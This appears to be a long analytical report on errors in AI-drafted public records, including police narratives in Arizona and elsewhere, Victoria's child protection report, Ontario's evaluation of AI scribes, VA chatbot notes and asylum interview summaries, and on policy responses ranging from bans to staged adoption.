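Harrington's argument fits how judges normally treat these statements. They routinely find probable cause from secondhand information, such as an officer's summary of what a witness said. If an officer truthfully swears that a statement is correct, it shouldn't matter who first drafted it. But a judge generally knows who the source of secondhand information is and can consider whether that person was in a position to know, while a judge reading an AI draft may not know whether a sentence has any human source.

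The odds also make Quidera's release hard to justify. Probable cause requires much less than proof, and the speed, the smell, the open containers and the test result all pointed toward drunk driving. If each had a 5% chance of being invented, and the errors were independent, all four would be false about six times in a million. The real chance would be higher because inventions tend to cluster, and nobody has measured the actual rate for police drafts. Still, the trooper would have had to sign an extraordinarily bad draft for nothing in it to support the arrest.

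Doubts about AI drafting matter most when a charge depends on one sentence. In Gilbert, a single invented threat could have changed the outcome of the felony charge, just as the invented reach in the pocket example could decide whether the search was legal. The Gilbert order is easier to defend than the Quidera ruling because Fenzel examined what the narrative established for each charge before reducing its weight.

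The rulings could also discourage police from disclosing AI use. Fenzel had a reason to doubt Quidera's arrest report because its last paragraph mentioned Truleo. If the trooper had deleted that paragraph, the report would have looked like any other, and Quidera might well have stayed in custody or faced stricter conditions. Departments in Indiana and Colorado turned off Draft One's default disclosure before any judge treated such a disclosure as a reason to doubt a report. California and Utah require disclosure, but elsewhere a department could respond to rulings like these by removing the disclosure instead of improving its checks.

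In the Gilbert case, Fenzel objected to how little the disclosure revealed, so a report might get more weight if the officer explained more. That would reward openness, but only if judges apply the idea consistently and somebody looks for undisclosed use. A court could also ask every officer whether software helped with the statement, not just those who volunteer it. Until courts or agencies take steps like these, an officer who used software is safer not disclosing it.

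Arizona's courts already had reasons to be wary of AI. An attorney faced discipline in April 2026 for filing motions with fake case citations, the Phoenix Focal reports. On September 30, the state's Court of Appeals ordered a new sentencing for a man convicted of manslaughter because the judge had considered an AI-generated video of the victim addressing the court. Everyone in that courtroom could see that the video was artificial, but Fenzel's difficulty was that nothing in a police narrative distinguishes a sentence software made up from one an officer remembers.

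### What the county attorney and the state police require

On November 10, Tom Van Dorn, who handles relations with police for the Maricopa County Attorney's Office, emailed law enforcement agencies a draft disclosure for their reports. The television station ABC15 obtained the email, and Grigg (2026) reported on it in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. The Phoenix Focal presents the guidance as following both of Fenzel's rulings, but Gilbert police made their arrest two days after the email, so Van Dorn was probably reacting to the Quidera case. He admitted that prosecutors didn't yet know exactly what judges wanted.

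The table compares his wording with the two disclosures that Fenzel had doubts about.

| Disclosure | How it describes the AI's part | Assurance about the content |
|---|---|---|
| Quidera report (Truleo) | "Generated with assistance from" the software | It reflects the officer's observations and recollections, and all facts come solely from the officer's account. |
| Gilbert report (Draft One) | "Generated using Draft One by Axon" | The officer reviewed and edited it and believes it reflects their recollection. |
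| County attorney's template | "Solely as an administrative writing aid", for grammar, organization, formatting and clarity | All factual information came from the officer's own investigation. AI didn't independently establish facts, determine probable cause or form conclusions. The officer takes full responsibility. |

The template is longer than the other two, but its main assurance is very close to the one in Quidera's report, which Fenzel didn't find sufficient. Because the paragraph is the same for every case, it also wouldn't tell a judge how much AI contributed to a particular narrative.

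More seriously, the template may be untrue for the tools that Arizona police use. It accurately describes an officer who writes a report and then asks software to fix the grammar, but Draft One writes the first version and selects what to include from the transcript. An officer who signs the template after using Draft One has arguably made a false statement about how the report was written, even if every fact in it is correct. A defense lawyer with Axon's logs could then show the jury that the AI did much more than edit. The template could therefore create the credibility problem that Clark wanted to spare officers in King County. His office would have refused the report anyway, because its ban covered any help from AI.

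The Arizona Department of Public Safety, which employs the trooper who arrested Quidera, has a stricter policy on paper. Raul Garcia, who represents the department, told ABC News that troopers may use AI only to help prepare a narrative and remain its authors. Before submitting a report, they must compare the draft with body-camera footage and other available evidence, verify the times, names, locations and actions, and correct any errors. They also need approved training, and a supervisor must review the report before it enters the official record.

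A check like this might catch a false movement or an invented test result, but it takes time that a trooper working after midnight may not have before the first hearing. Garcia described the rules but did not say whether the trooper had followed them in this case, and the department declined to discuss it.

The disclosure in Quidera's report didn't mention a comparison with the footage. If the trooper had made that comparison, Fenzel would have learned more from a sentence about it than from the assurance that everything reflected the officer's recollections. The defense could also have checked that sentence against a log of who played the video.

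### An immigration agent's ChatGPT narrative

Fenzel had no evidence that the reports in front of him were wrong. Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, had footage to compare with the reports when she ruled in a civil lawsuit over immigration agents' use of force in November 2025. HSToday's *AI Is Not a Witness* says that a footnote in her 223-page opinion described an agent who had given ChatGPT one sentence and several images and asked for a "professional narrative" of the encounter. The article also says that use-of-force reports written with ChatGPT didn't match body-camera footage.

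A few images can show where people stood at particular moments, but not what anyone said, what happened between those moments or why the agent decided to use force. A use-of-force report has to explain those things, and one sentence from the agent can't have covered them all.

When a report doesn't match the video, the error may have come from the AI or from the agent, who could have misremembered the encounter or described it falsely in the original sentence. To find out which, someone would need the agent's prompt, ChatGPT's answer, the final report and the footage. Whichever explanation is right, the report is a poor account of what happened, and a judge can reasonably trust its signer less.

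The footnote is a limited precedent because Ellis was assessing the agents' credibility in one lawsuit, and her remark doesn't set a rule for when police may use chatbots. Its practical value is in showing that a court with video can check whether a narrative reflects what the officer saw, which Fenzel could only wonder about.

### Invented facts in prosecutors' work

In September 2026, the district attorney in Nevada County, California, faced scrutiny over allegations that prosecutors had used generative AI and that facts it fabricated had ended up in criminal cases, according to CBS News' *Nevada County DA faces scrutiny after prosecutors allegedly used generative AI*. These allegations are not court findings, and they don't imply that a prosecutor meant to deceive anyone, because a user can believe a fact that software fabricated and pass it on.

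Invented facts are harder to catch than the fake case citations that have embarrassed many lawyers, including the one in Arizona. A judge's clerk can look up a citation in a minute and find that the case doesn't exist. To catch an invented fact in a prosecutor's filing, the defense has to compare the filing with the police reports, witness statements and recordings behind it.

That comparison is possible because a prosecutor wasn't at the scene, so every fact in the filing should come from the file. A police report is harder to check this way because the officer is often the original source. If an officer's report contains an invented detail, a prosecutor's filing can repeat it accurately, and comparing the two won't reveal the error.

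### A criminal investigation in Derbyshire

In England, Derbyshire Constabulary announced in June 2026 that it had opened a criminal investigation into an allegation of perverting the course of justice, after an officer's "alleged use of AI systems" to create evidential material in a number of cases. The force took the officer off frontline duties but made no arrests, according to Sky News' *Derbyshire police officer investigated for using AI to 'create evidence'* (2026). The force didn't name the officer or describe the suspected misconduct in detail. The case appears to be the first of its kind known in Britain, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026).

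The phrase "create evidential material" could mean that an officer asked a chatbot to turn real interview notes into a witness statement and didn't notice that it had added details. It could also mean that an officer asked for a statement from a witness who never gave one. The documents might look much the same, but the offense requires an intention to pervert the course of justice. An officer who knowingly invented a statement would have that intention, whether or not they used AI. One who carelessly signed a faulty draft wouldn't, though the force could still discipline them.

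Investigators will therefore need to show more than that a statement is false. The officer's prompts, if they still exist, could help a lot. A request to tidy up notes would suggest an honest purpose, but an officer would find it very hard to explain asking the AI to add an eyewitness.

The same week as the investigation, a national British police center called PoliceAI opened to promote responsible use of the technology. Its head, Alex Murray, warned that several forces had received instructions to stop drafting documents such as court statements with AI, because the results might not be reliable. He said he didn't know of any prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse. That is somewhat reassuring, but a case collapses only if someone discovers the problem, which may not happen if the defendant pleads guilty after reading a false statement.

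The Crown Prosecution Service is working with the force and has been contacting defense teams and courts about cases that the officer's alleged conduct may have affected. Finding all of those cases could be difficult. If the officer used an approved tool with good logs, investigators could search for every document it produced. If the officer used a public chatbot, they may have to piece together a list of documents from the officer's devices and accounts, then compare each statement with any surviving notes or recordings.

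## What have audits and inquiries found in health, social care and other public records?

Managers at a government department in Australia had no record of what a worker had typed into ChatGPT, so senior staff read through 796 child protection cases for signs that the worker had used it. Investigators in Derbyshire may face a similar search.

### A court report in Victoria

In 2023, a child protection worker in the state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a Children's Court report about a young child whose parents were charged with sexual offenses, though not against the child. The court had temporarily removed the child from their care and needed the report to decide on longer-term protection. The report described the father using the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll among the family's strengths, as a sign that the parents had provided "age-appropriate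 toys".

The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, the state's privacy regulator, describes the case in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024). Its investigators met senior staff and examined extracts from the worker's report, audit logs and internal correspondence.

These court reports have to cover a family's strengths as well as the risks to the child, and toys are an obvious strength to list. ChatGPT probably followed that pattern. The sentence treated evidence of danger as evidence of good care, but the doll was real, so someone who checked only whether each fact had a source could have missed the mistake.

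The worker told the department that they had checked ChatGPT's text and changed it where necessary. The team manager then reviewed and signed off the report. Both missed the problem with the doll, which they could have found without a recording or any memory of the case because the two passages contradicted each other. A department lawyer read the report about a week later, on the day of a further hearing, and noticed its unusual language and weak assessment of the risks. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one.

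According to the regulator, the error didn't change any decision about the child, but it could have, because it made the home look safer than it was. The mother, the father and the child's carer said they felt anxious or overwhelmed when they learned that their details had gone to OpenAI.

The investigators never saw the prompts, because ChatGPT keeps the history in the user's own account and the department's logs recorded only visits to the site. The worker denied entering any personal information. The regulator concluded that the worker probably had, partly because colleagues said the worker had typed in clients' names while showing them how the tool worked. The worker admitted to about a month of regular use, but colleagues said the team had known about it for three or four months, possibly longer.

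### One hundred suspect cases

The department then reviewed every case that the worker's unit had handled over 12 months. The reviewers found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of the 796 cases. The suspect documents included court reports, case notes and risk assessments.

That number is only a rough guide to how often the unit used ChatGPT. The reviewers relied heavily on style, such as American spelling or glowing descriptions of parents, and they sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from the unit's generally poor work. They could have missed workers who edited the software's text well and suspected workers who naturally wrote in an elaborate style. The police supervisors in the experiment by Adams and his team did no better than chance at a similar task.

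One passage that the regulator gives as an example of suspicious writing described a family's home, with empty pizza boxes in the kitchen, mildew on the bathroom walls and overflowing trash cans. The worker at the center of the case said they used ChatGPT partly to turn bullet points into paragraphs. ChatGPT only rephrased these details if they were in the notes behind the passage, but if the notes said just that the house was dirty, it may have made them up, and a court could have taken them for things that a worker saw. The regulator doesn't establish whether the details were true.

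The department decided that none of the other documents distorted the risk to a child as badly as the first report. The regulator agreed after reading nine samples the department supplied.

ChatGPT use extended well beyond one unit. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the department's workforce, visited the site between July and December 2023. The chief information officer emailed them to ask how they used AI, and ten replied.

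The regulator found serious breaches of two privacy principles, which require organizations to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it. It ordered the department to tell child protection staff not to use such tools, to block 15 of them by name and to look regularly for new ones. The blocks had to stay in place until November 5, 2026. They didn't cover AI features inside ordinary search engines, and a block on the department's systems can't stop a worker from using a personal phone. None of the six required actions addressed how managers review reports, although a manager had approved the report in this case.

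The department accepted that it had breached both principles, but said the investigation had not found any employee using AI to write material for sensitive cases. The regulator replied that it had found such use.

### Twenty approved scribes in Ontario

Evaluators working for the Canadian province of Ontario found errors in AI scribes, but the province still approved the scribes for doctors to buy.

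Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, ran the selection with advice from health bodies. It sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and the vendors sent back the notes that their scribes produced. Medical professionals then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. The province's auditors later went through the evaluators' comments on the 20 vendors that won approval. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) gives these results:

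| Problem in the notes | Vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Key mental health details missing from at least one of the two notes | 17 |
| Mental health details missing from both notes | 6 |

Some of the notes included blood tests or a referral for therapy that nobody in the recordings had mentioned. Another included the phrase "no masses found", though nobody discussed masses in the recordings. A doctor who read that a year later could reasonably think someone had checked the patient for lumps.

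The nine vendors with invented content make up 45% of the total, but each vendor's product wrote two notes, so the share of notes with inventions may be lower. If every note had the same chance *q* of containing an invention, independent of the others, the chance that both of a vendor's notes were free of inventions would be (1 − *q*)². Setting this equal to 55%, the share of vendors with no invented content, gives a *q* of about 26%. That is between the 11.5% of drafts in which UC Davis doctors noticed inventions and the 35% estimated from the Tortus experiments.

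The real rate could be higher or lower than 26%. All the vendors worked from the same two recordings, so something unusual in one recording could have affected many products. A single drug name that was hard to hear might explain most of the 12 wrong drugs. On the other hand, the vendors produced their notes out of the evaluators' sight. They had to declare that they hadn't edited the notes, but nothing stopped them from running a recording several times and sending the best result. If any did, doctors should expect more errors than the test showed.

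Products with these faults were able to win approval because the scoring system gave little weight to accuracy. Bids needed 371 of a possible 530 points to pass. Accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points (4%), with no minimum score, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). Approved vendors averaged 405 points, including 12 for accuracy. A vendor with those scores would still have passed by 22 points if it had scored zero for accuracy.

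Vendors also had to describe how they guard against bias, but they didn't have to supply test results. The auditors were concerned that scribes could misinterpret people with different accents.

That left the doctor as the main protection against errors. OntarioMD, which advised on the selection, issued guidelines telling doctors to review the notes, but the scribes didn't have to include a step where doctors confirmed their review. The auditors recommended adding one, and Supply Ontario agreed to explore with vendors whether this is feasible. A confirmation would make it clearer who is responsible for the note. But Draft One already has this step, and a hurried user can complete it without checking anything.

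Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy more weight in future purchases. It argued that its mandatory requirements and scored criteria together gave accuracy enough weight. That argument isn't very convincing, because vendors met the mandatory requirements by vouching for their own products. The agency did agree to set minimum scores in the technical evaluation and to consider live demonstrations.

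Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors happened during testing, not at medical appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The audit doesn't identify a patient who came to harm. But tests are meant to predict how a product will perform in real appointments, and these products went on to the approved list.

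A better defense is that the results are getting old. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, reports that participants in a discussion of the audit pointed out that the tools change fast and that the findings apply to products in use through summer 2025. Current versions may well make fewer mistakes, but they may also make different ones, so the province has good reason to repeat the test regularly.

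### No reports of AI errors among US veterans' records

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national health system for veterans. It gives its staff two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, that they may use with patients' information. A clinician can paste in a transcript or notes and ask for a finished entry for the medical record.

The VA Office of Inspector General reviewed the clinical use of generative AI chat tools at the department between October 2025 and February 2026 (*Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, 2026). Inspectors interviewed VA leaders, read internal documents and examined an app in which staff shared their prompts. Of the 135 prompts in the app, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. The VA could not tell inspectors how many notes in patients' records had come from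 a chatbot, because it had no way to label or trace them.

The inspectors then searched the system staff use to report medical errors and near misses. It receives about 180,000 reports a year, and none mentioned AI.

The chatbots may have caused errors that were reported without any mention of AI. If a chatbot puts the wrong dose in a note, a clinician signs it and a nurse gives the patient that dose, the nurse would file a report about a wrong dose. The reporting form had no category for AI, and nothing in the note would show the nurse that a chatbot had written it. The AI lead at the VA's patient safety center confirmed that staff may file such a report under what happened to the patient. The center had asked in 2025 to add AI to the listed causes, but nobody had made a formal decision.

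The VA classed its ambient scribe as "high-impact", which meant testing it before use, monitoring it and training its users, but the chatbots could write the same kind of note without any of these steps. VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and said users were responsible for checking the results. One leader told the inspectors that federal guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level".

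The inspectors rejected the comparison with a search engine because a chatbot writes new text that can go straight into a patient's record, whereas a search engine finds existing pages. Most uses of a general chatbot carry little risk, and no department could test every prompt in advance. But clinical notes were the most common clinical use among the shared prompts, so the VA could have started by testing those.

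The inspectors didn't check any notes for accuracy. To show the danger, they cited experiments at Tortus by Asgari and colleagues, which found hallucinations in 1.5% of sentences. The VA's rate could be much higher or lower, because the results depended heavily on the prompts, and VA staff write their own without central review.

The VA Office of Inspector General first warned the VA in January 2026, in its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). VA leaders responded by giving the patient safety center a seat on a committee that assesses AI, and the center planned to add an AI category to the reporting form. The final report in June recommended that the VA define which clinical uses are allowed, consider giving the chatbots the same safeguards as the scribe, and build AI into its existing safety monitoring. The VA accepted the first recommendation "in principle"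 and the other two in full, with a target date of April 2027. None of the three recommendations expressly requires the VA to label notes that a chatbot helped write. Without a label, the new category will help only when the person filing the report knows that a chatbot was used.

The inspectors used Copilot Chat in their own review to go through interview transcripts and other documents. They say they checked its output against the originals and took full responsibility for the report.

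### Consent that a patient says he never gave

Jose Saucedo had an appointment in July 2025 at a clinic belonging to Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system. When he later read his medical notes, he learned that the clinic had recorded the visit with Abridge, the ambient scribe clinicians also used in the Hawaii pilot. According to his lawsuit, the notes documented that patients "were advised" about the recording and "consented". Saucedo says neither happened. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) describes the allegations.

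Saucedo filed the suit in late November 2025 in San Diego County and asked the court to let him represent other patients too. He wants damages and a correction to his records, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. He also wants the court to stop Sharp from using the tool without proper consent. According to the suit's estimate, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, but that figure doesn't show how many of them have a false sentence in their notes. Sharp told de Marco that it couldn't comment on a pending case.

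If the allegation is true, the sentence about consent is an invented detail, though a language model probably didn't produce it by predicting likely words. The suit claims that the software inserted such statements automatically. A standard sentence of this kind would be false for any patient whose doctor hadn't asked for consent. The doctor was well placed to catch the error, having known whether anyone had asked, but people who read a lot of notes get used to skipping the standard parts.

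California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. If a patient complained, a clinic would want the sentence in the notes as evidence of consent, but here the clinic's own software allegedly invented that sentence.

The recording might help show whether a doctor asked Saucedo for consent, but it may no longer exist. According to the suit, the clinic apologized to him, acknowledged recording him, and told him that the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. Unless somebody preserved it, it was probably gone before he sued. Even a complete recording might not settle the question, because a doctor could have asked for consent before the recording began.

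### Social workers' own checks

Social workers in Britain have taken up AI transcription quickly. One tool was in use at 85 local authorities in 2025, according to *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026). Parker is an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. Her article describes the institute's study of social workers and the people who buy and evaluate these tools at 17 authorities.

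The social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic about the tools. They typically spend only about a fifth of the week face to face with the people they help, and many said the tools gave them more time with them. They had also caught serious mistakes, from garbled names to false reports that someone had suicidal thoughts. A false report like that could lead to an urgent intervention in a family's life, and it could stay on file for years and affect how the next social worker sees a parent.

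Some social workers spent a few minutes checking a document and others spent hours. The institute's report, which Rowley quotes in *Scribe and Prejudice*, found that some had seen errors that could directly cause harm, while others were less aware of the risks. The people who check least may therefore be those who have never noticed an error, possibly because they check so little.

The study was small and relied on what people told the researchers, so it can't show how many errors remained in the files. It does give examples of review working, which the other inquiries mostly lack. It also suggests that effective review depends on workers having time. One team leader thought managers might later use the time saved to increase caseloads, which would take away the hours that the most careful workers spend checking.

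Social workers are personally accountable for what they sign, and the institute's researchers warned that they could face "professional or legal repercussions" for inaccurate notes, according to *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, published by the British Association of Social Workers (BASW). Parker argues that they may be taking on risks they cannot assess. They can correct a false statement about suicidal thoughts, but a slight tendency to describe women's needs differently from men's would be very hard to see in one document. An authority could look for that tendency by comparing many summaries, but Parker says that authorities lack detailed information on how the tools compare for bias or accuracy.

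### Summaries of asylum interviews

The British government tested a tool that summarizes the transcripts of asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials spend a lot of time analyzing these transcripts. Officials often judge whether applicants are truthful by looking for inconsistencies, so if a summary gave the wrong date for an arrest, an honest applicant could seem to have changed their story.

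In this trial, technical specialists read every summary before any caseworker saw it. They judged 9% to be inaccurate or incomplete and removed them, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Officials handled those cases in the usual way. Of the people who used the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in them.

Removing the bad summaries was the right way to protect applicants, but because caseworkers saw only summaries that had passed an expert's check, the trial didn't test whether they would catch errors themselves. If the Home Office used the tool without the specialists and the error rate stayed the same, about 90 of every 1,000 summaries would reach caseworkers with something wrong or missing. If caseworkers caught half of those, which is a guess because nobody has measured it, 45 applicants would have an official relying on a faulty summary.

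Keeping the specialists would use some of the time the summaries save, because someone has to read each transcript closely enough to judge its summary. The Home Office could instead have specialists check a random sample, which would at least show whether the error rate was rising.

In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked how the department makes sure that caseworkers don't receive inaccurate or incomplete summaries. The minister, Alex Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, replied that caseworkers can't use the tool to decide a claim and that it only assists them. That limit is important, but a summary can still influence the decision, especially if the official reads it instead of the transcript.

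A legal opinion reported by EIN, a British immigration law website, makes a similar point. It says the summary tool and a second tool that searches country information "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider". Campaigners at the Open Rights Group think the opinion could help applicants challenge decisions. The opinion describes the Home Office as already using both tools, but the ministerial answer with the error figures says the summary tool was not yet in operational use. The two statements may date from different times.

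Asylum summaries are much easier to check than the notes in Victoria and San Diego because the interview transcript still exists. A lawyer who learns that an official used a summary can compare it with the transcript line by line.

### Two police cases outside the courts

West Midlands Police's intelligence on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans included a match against West Ham that was never played. Football results are public, so anyone could have checked this in a few minutes, far more easily than anything said in an interview. The false match still became part of the case for banning the fans. The force at first believed that it came from a Google search, but it came from Copilot.

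The match was only one item in the intelligence, so the ban might have gone ahead without it. But the force's confusion over where the match came from shows how much a note of each item's source could have helped. A reader who saw "Copilot" next to an unfamiliar match would have had good reason to look it up, and the chief constable could have given the right explanation from the start.

Seattle's police watchdog opened an inquiry into AI-drafted emails and internal "Blue Team" reports after an allegation about an employee. Its published letter to the police chief (Seattle Office of Police Accountability, 2025) discusses the department's rules and doesn't mention a false detail. Since October 2023, a city policy had asked employees to credit AI when they used it, but the police manual didn't refer to that policy.

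The watchdog called for a police AI policy and suggested putting the city's rules into the manual. It advised requiring disclosure in reports only if the department was planning to adopt report-writing software. That leaves a gap, because officers can use a public chatbot whether or not their department buys anything. The letter also doesn't discuss whether anyone compared the employee's reports with other evidence. An inquiry limited to whether AI use was allowed may not establish whether the reports were true.

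### Who found the errors, and when

The table leaves out the VA and Seattle, where the inquiries didn't identify a particular error.

| Record | Who noticed the problem | When | Had someone already approved the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario test notes | Medical professionals marking the test | Before the province approved the scribes | No |
| Asylum summaries | Technical specialists | Before caseworkers saw them | No |
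| Social work documents | Social workers | While checking them | Probably not in most cases |
| Victorian court report | A department lawyer | About a week later, with the report already at court | Yes, the worker and the manager |
| Sharp notes (alleged) | The patient | After the note was in his record, and within about four months | Probably the clinician |
| West Midlands intelligence | Unclear, but the chief constable told a parliamentary committee about Copilot | After the ban | Yes, the force had supplied it as intelligence |

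The Ontario evaluators and the asylum specialists were better placed to find errors than most people who sign these records. Finding errors was their whole task, and they could compare the text with the recording or transcript. They hadn't written any of it and had no reason to hope that it was fine. A doctor signing notes at the end of a clinic has almost none of these advantages.

Errors that got past sign-off were found in less reliable ways. The Victorian lawyer happened to read the report closely before a hearing, and Saucedo happened to read his notes. If the lawyer had missed the error, the court could have gone on using the report, and the department had no other check that would obviously have caught it.

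These cases can't show how often sign-off fails. When a doctor deletes an invented allergy before signing, nobody opens an inquiry, so the successes mostly go unrecorded. Unnoticed failures are missing too, and the VA's empty search results suggest there could be many.

Investigators also established only limited harm. None of the official inquiries found that an invented detail had changed a patient's treatment, a child's placement or the outcome of an asylum claim. This is partly because Ontario and the Home Office caught the errors in tests, and partly because the VA's inspectors had no way to connect an error to a chatbot. The clearest effects were the distress of the family in Victoria and the false match's contribution to the case against the Maccabi fans.

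Saucedo's case suggests that health services could rely more on patients to check their own records. A patient knows whether a doctor asked for consent or examined their chest, and can check for free. But patients are most likely to complain about errors that hurt them. The mistake about the doll favored the parents, who knew the facts better than anyone at the department but had the least reason to correct it. The child was too young to read the report.

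## Should AI drafting be banned, restricted or redesigned?

Victoria's regulator barred ChatGPT from child protection work, while Ontario left doctors to check AI-drafted records. Most of the detailed proposals concern police departments, which face a similar choice.

### The case for a ban

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposes letting officers draft reports with AI at all. Better software could resolve some of its objections, such as invented details and poor transcription of Black English, but not others. A post on the ACLU of Oregon website calls a draft's effect on an officer's memory "not even theoretically solvable". Even a perfectly accurate draft would reach officers before they had given their own account. The post also points out that in the experiment with 92 supervisors, the AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read.

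The memory argument is strong against software that drafts from the body camera, but much weaker against AI drafting in general. In 2024 Stanley himself suggested that officers instead record a spoken account, which software would transcribe and lightly tidy, and that departments keep the audio. The report would then start from the officer's memory, and anyone could later compare it with what the officer said. So the ACLU's main objection is to where a draft gets its facts. Much would depend on how light the tidying was, since Hertfordshire's ADA attributed academic language to witnesses.

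Some prosecutors also want AI kept out of reports. King County prosecutors refuse AI-assisted narratives, and police in Hennepin County, Minnesota, have assured the county attorney, Mary Moriarty, that they won't use AI to write reports. *AI-Generated Police Reports* (Green, 2025), a brief for Fair and Just Prosecution, shows how a small error could change a court's ruling on whether a search was legal. Suppose a car's owner refuses a search and a passenger advises the owner to allow it. If the draft attributes the passenger's words to the owner, a court could wrongly find that the owner consented.

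Green also argues that the effort of writing a report discourages officers from filing trivial cases, so faster drafting could overwhelm prosecutors. But that would happen only if the tools saved a lot of time, which the Manchester trial didn't find. Green doubts it too, and if that doubt is justified, this objection is weak.

Officers can also still use public chatbots if a department bans approved tools. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven’t approved?*, found no rule on unapproved AI in policing from any authority above the individual agency. The FBI's security policy for criminal justice data, dated June 2026, mentions artificial intelligence once, in a passage about malware. Its general limits on sharing data still apply, but an officer may not think of using a chatbot as sharing data. Nobody knows how many officers would turn to chatbots if Draft One were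 banned, but the drafts they got would be based on a few typed words instead of a recording.

### What a vendor could gain from the wording

Companies that sell software for drafting police reports often also sell equipment that appears in those reports. Stanley (2026) argues in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that this gives them a reason to influence the text. Axon makes Tasers, drones and license plate readers. If a Taser failed to stop someone or caused a serious injury, Axon would have an interest in how the report described it.

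Stanley's evidence that companies care what police reports say comes from Vigilant Solutions, which sold license plate readers. In a training slideshow, Vigilant advised officers to leave the readers out of their reports if they could, because mentioning them might "teach offenders how to defeat future investigations". The ACLU of Northern California obtained the slideshow through a records lawsuit. Vigilant was also facing a controversy over sharing data with immigration authorities. Motorola Solutions bought the company in 2019 and now sells an AI report-writing product, so it could in principle put the same advice into the software's instructions, where officers wouldn't see it.

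Stanley doubts that any company is doing this yet. A vendor caught doing it would endanger its contracts and every case in which its software was used. A ban on AI drafting wouldn't remove the incentive, since Vigilant gave its advice to officers who wrote their own reports. But software would make the practice harder to notice and could spread it to hundreds of departments at once.

This could happen even if nobody planned it. Axon intends Draft One to learn each agency's preferred wording by comparing drafts with finished reports. If officers in one agency routinely deleted mentions of plate readers, the software might learn to leave them out.

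A vendor's software may also have to describe a competitor's products. *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police* (Stanley and Yu, 2026) describes how Axon and Flock, the leading provider of license plate readers, ended their partnership in a public quarrel in early 2025. A Texas sheriff's office used Axon's Draft One to help write a report about searching more than 80,000 Flock cameras for a woman who had had an abortion, according to 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*. There is no sign that the software slanted that report.

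Researchers could test the software for slant by giving it pairs of transcripts that differ only in the device involved and counting how often each draft mentions the device. They would need access to the product, so Stanley's argument supports compulsory outside testing at least as well as it supports a ban.

### Adoption in stages

The Federation of American Scientists bases its proposal on the small size of most US law enforcement agencies. About three-quarters have fewer than 25 officers and therefore hardly any technical staff. They can't test the software themselves, and most companies that would advise them want to make a sale.

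The Federation would have the Justice Department's research arm fund studies, test each product and major update, and give agencies the results. A federal standards agency already does something similar for facial recognition. Each police department would then write a plan covering the product, training, transparency and quality control. The department would start with a few officers and low-risk reports, such as traffic incidents, expand only if checks went well, and prohibit public chatbots.

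The Federation's memo draws on a 2025 Carnegie Mellon University project in which researchers produced police reports with three kinds of generative AI. In one assault case, the input stated that the victim hadn't gone to a medical facility and gave no reason. The resulting report stated that the victim had refused to go.

The researchers also asked experienced officers to correct prewritten reports that contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. This is closer to an officer's real task than rating mammograms is. The officers missed many of the problems, including a serious one, a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when police encountered him. The memo gives no counts, and the officers were in a university exercise and had no training in editing AI text.

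The proposal's weakness is its timing. Hundreds of departments already use these tools, and the Federation doesn't propose a federal mandate for them to stop or write a plan. A supporter of a ban could fairly ask why defendants should bear the risk while research continues. The Federation's answer depends on minor cases being low-risk, which may not be true.

### Leaving it to the officer

Axon warns in its guide that drafts may be inaccurate and tells officers that "it is YOUR responsibility to carefully review the draft". Departments that accept this often have pressing reasons. Daily Press reports that some are turning to Draft One while they struggle to staff basic functions. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, thinks the software could free up a quarter of an officer's time.

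It is reasonable to hold officers responsible for AI-drafted text in their reports. They already answer for what they sign, including text from a template, and a clear rule stops them from blaming the software in court.

But responsibility mainly determines who answers for an error once somebody has found it. Having their names at the bottom wouldn't have helped the officers at Carnegie Mellon find the knife. If Axon wants officers to be the main safeguard, it needs to give them a practical way to check each sentence.

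### What participants in a British workshop thought

For *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues brought together 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and 4 academics for a day. Mixed groups discussed 13 police uses of AI, with a focus on racial bias, and rated each as low, medium or unacceptable risk. Drafting reports from body cameras wasn't on the list, but two of the uses were similar.

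One group rated AI analysis and summaries of incident reports as low risk, and two rated them medium. Opinions differed more on software that transcribes or translates victims' calls, statements and interviews: one group rated it low risk, three medium and one unacceptable. The group that rejected it feared that the software would misunderstand victims and witnesses, and that cultural misunderstandings would harm Black people in particular. Participants were more comfortable with transcription of material that wouldn't become evidence, and considered it unacceptable for evidence in court. That view would be hard to reconcile with Hertfordshire's ADA, which drafted witness statements for criminal cases.

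They also doubted the promised efficiency. One worksheet asked, "how much time is being saved if everything is being checked over?"

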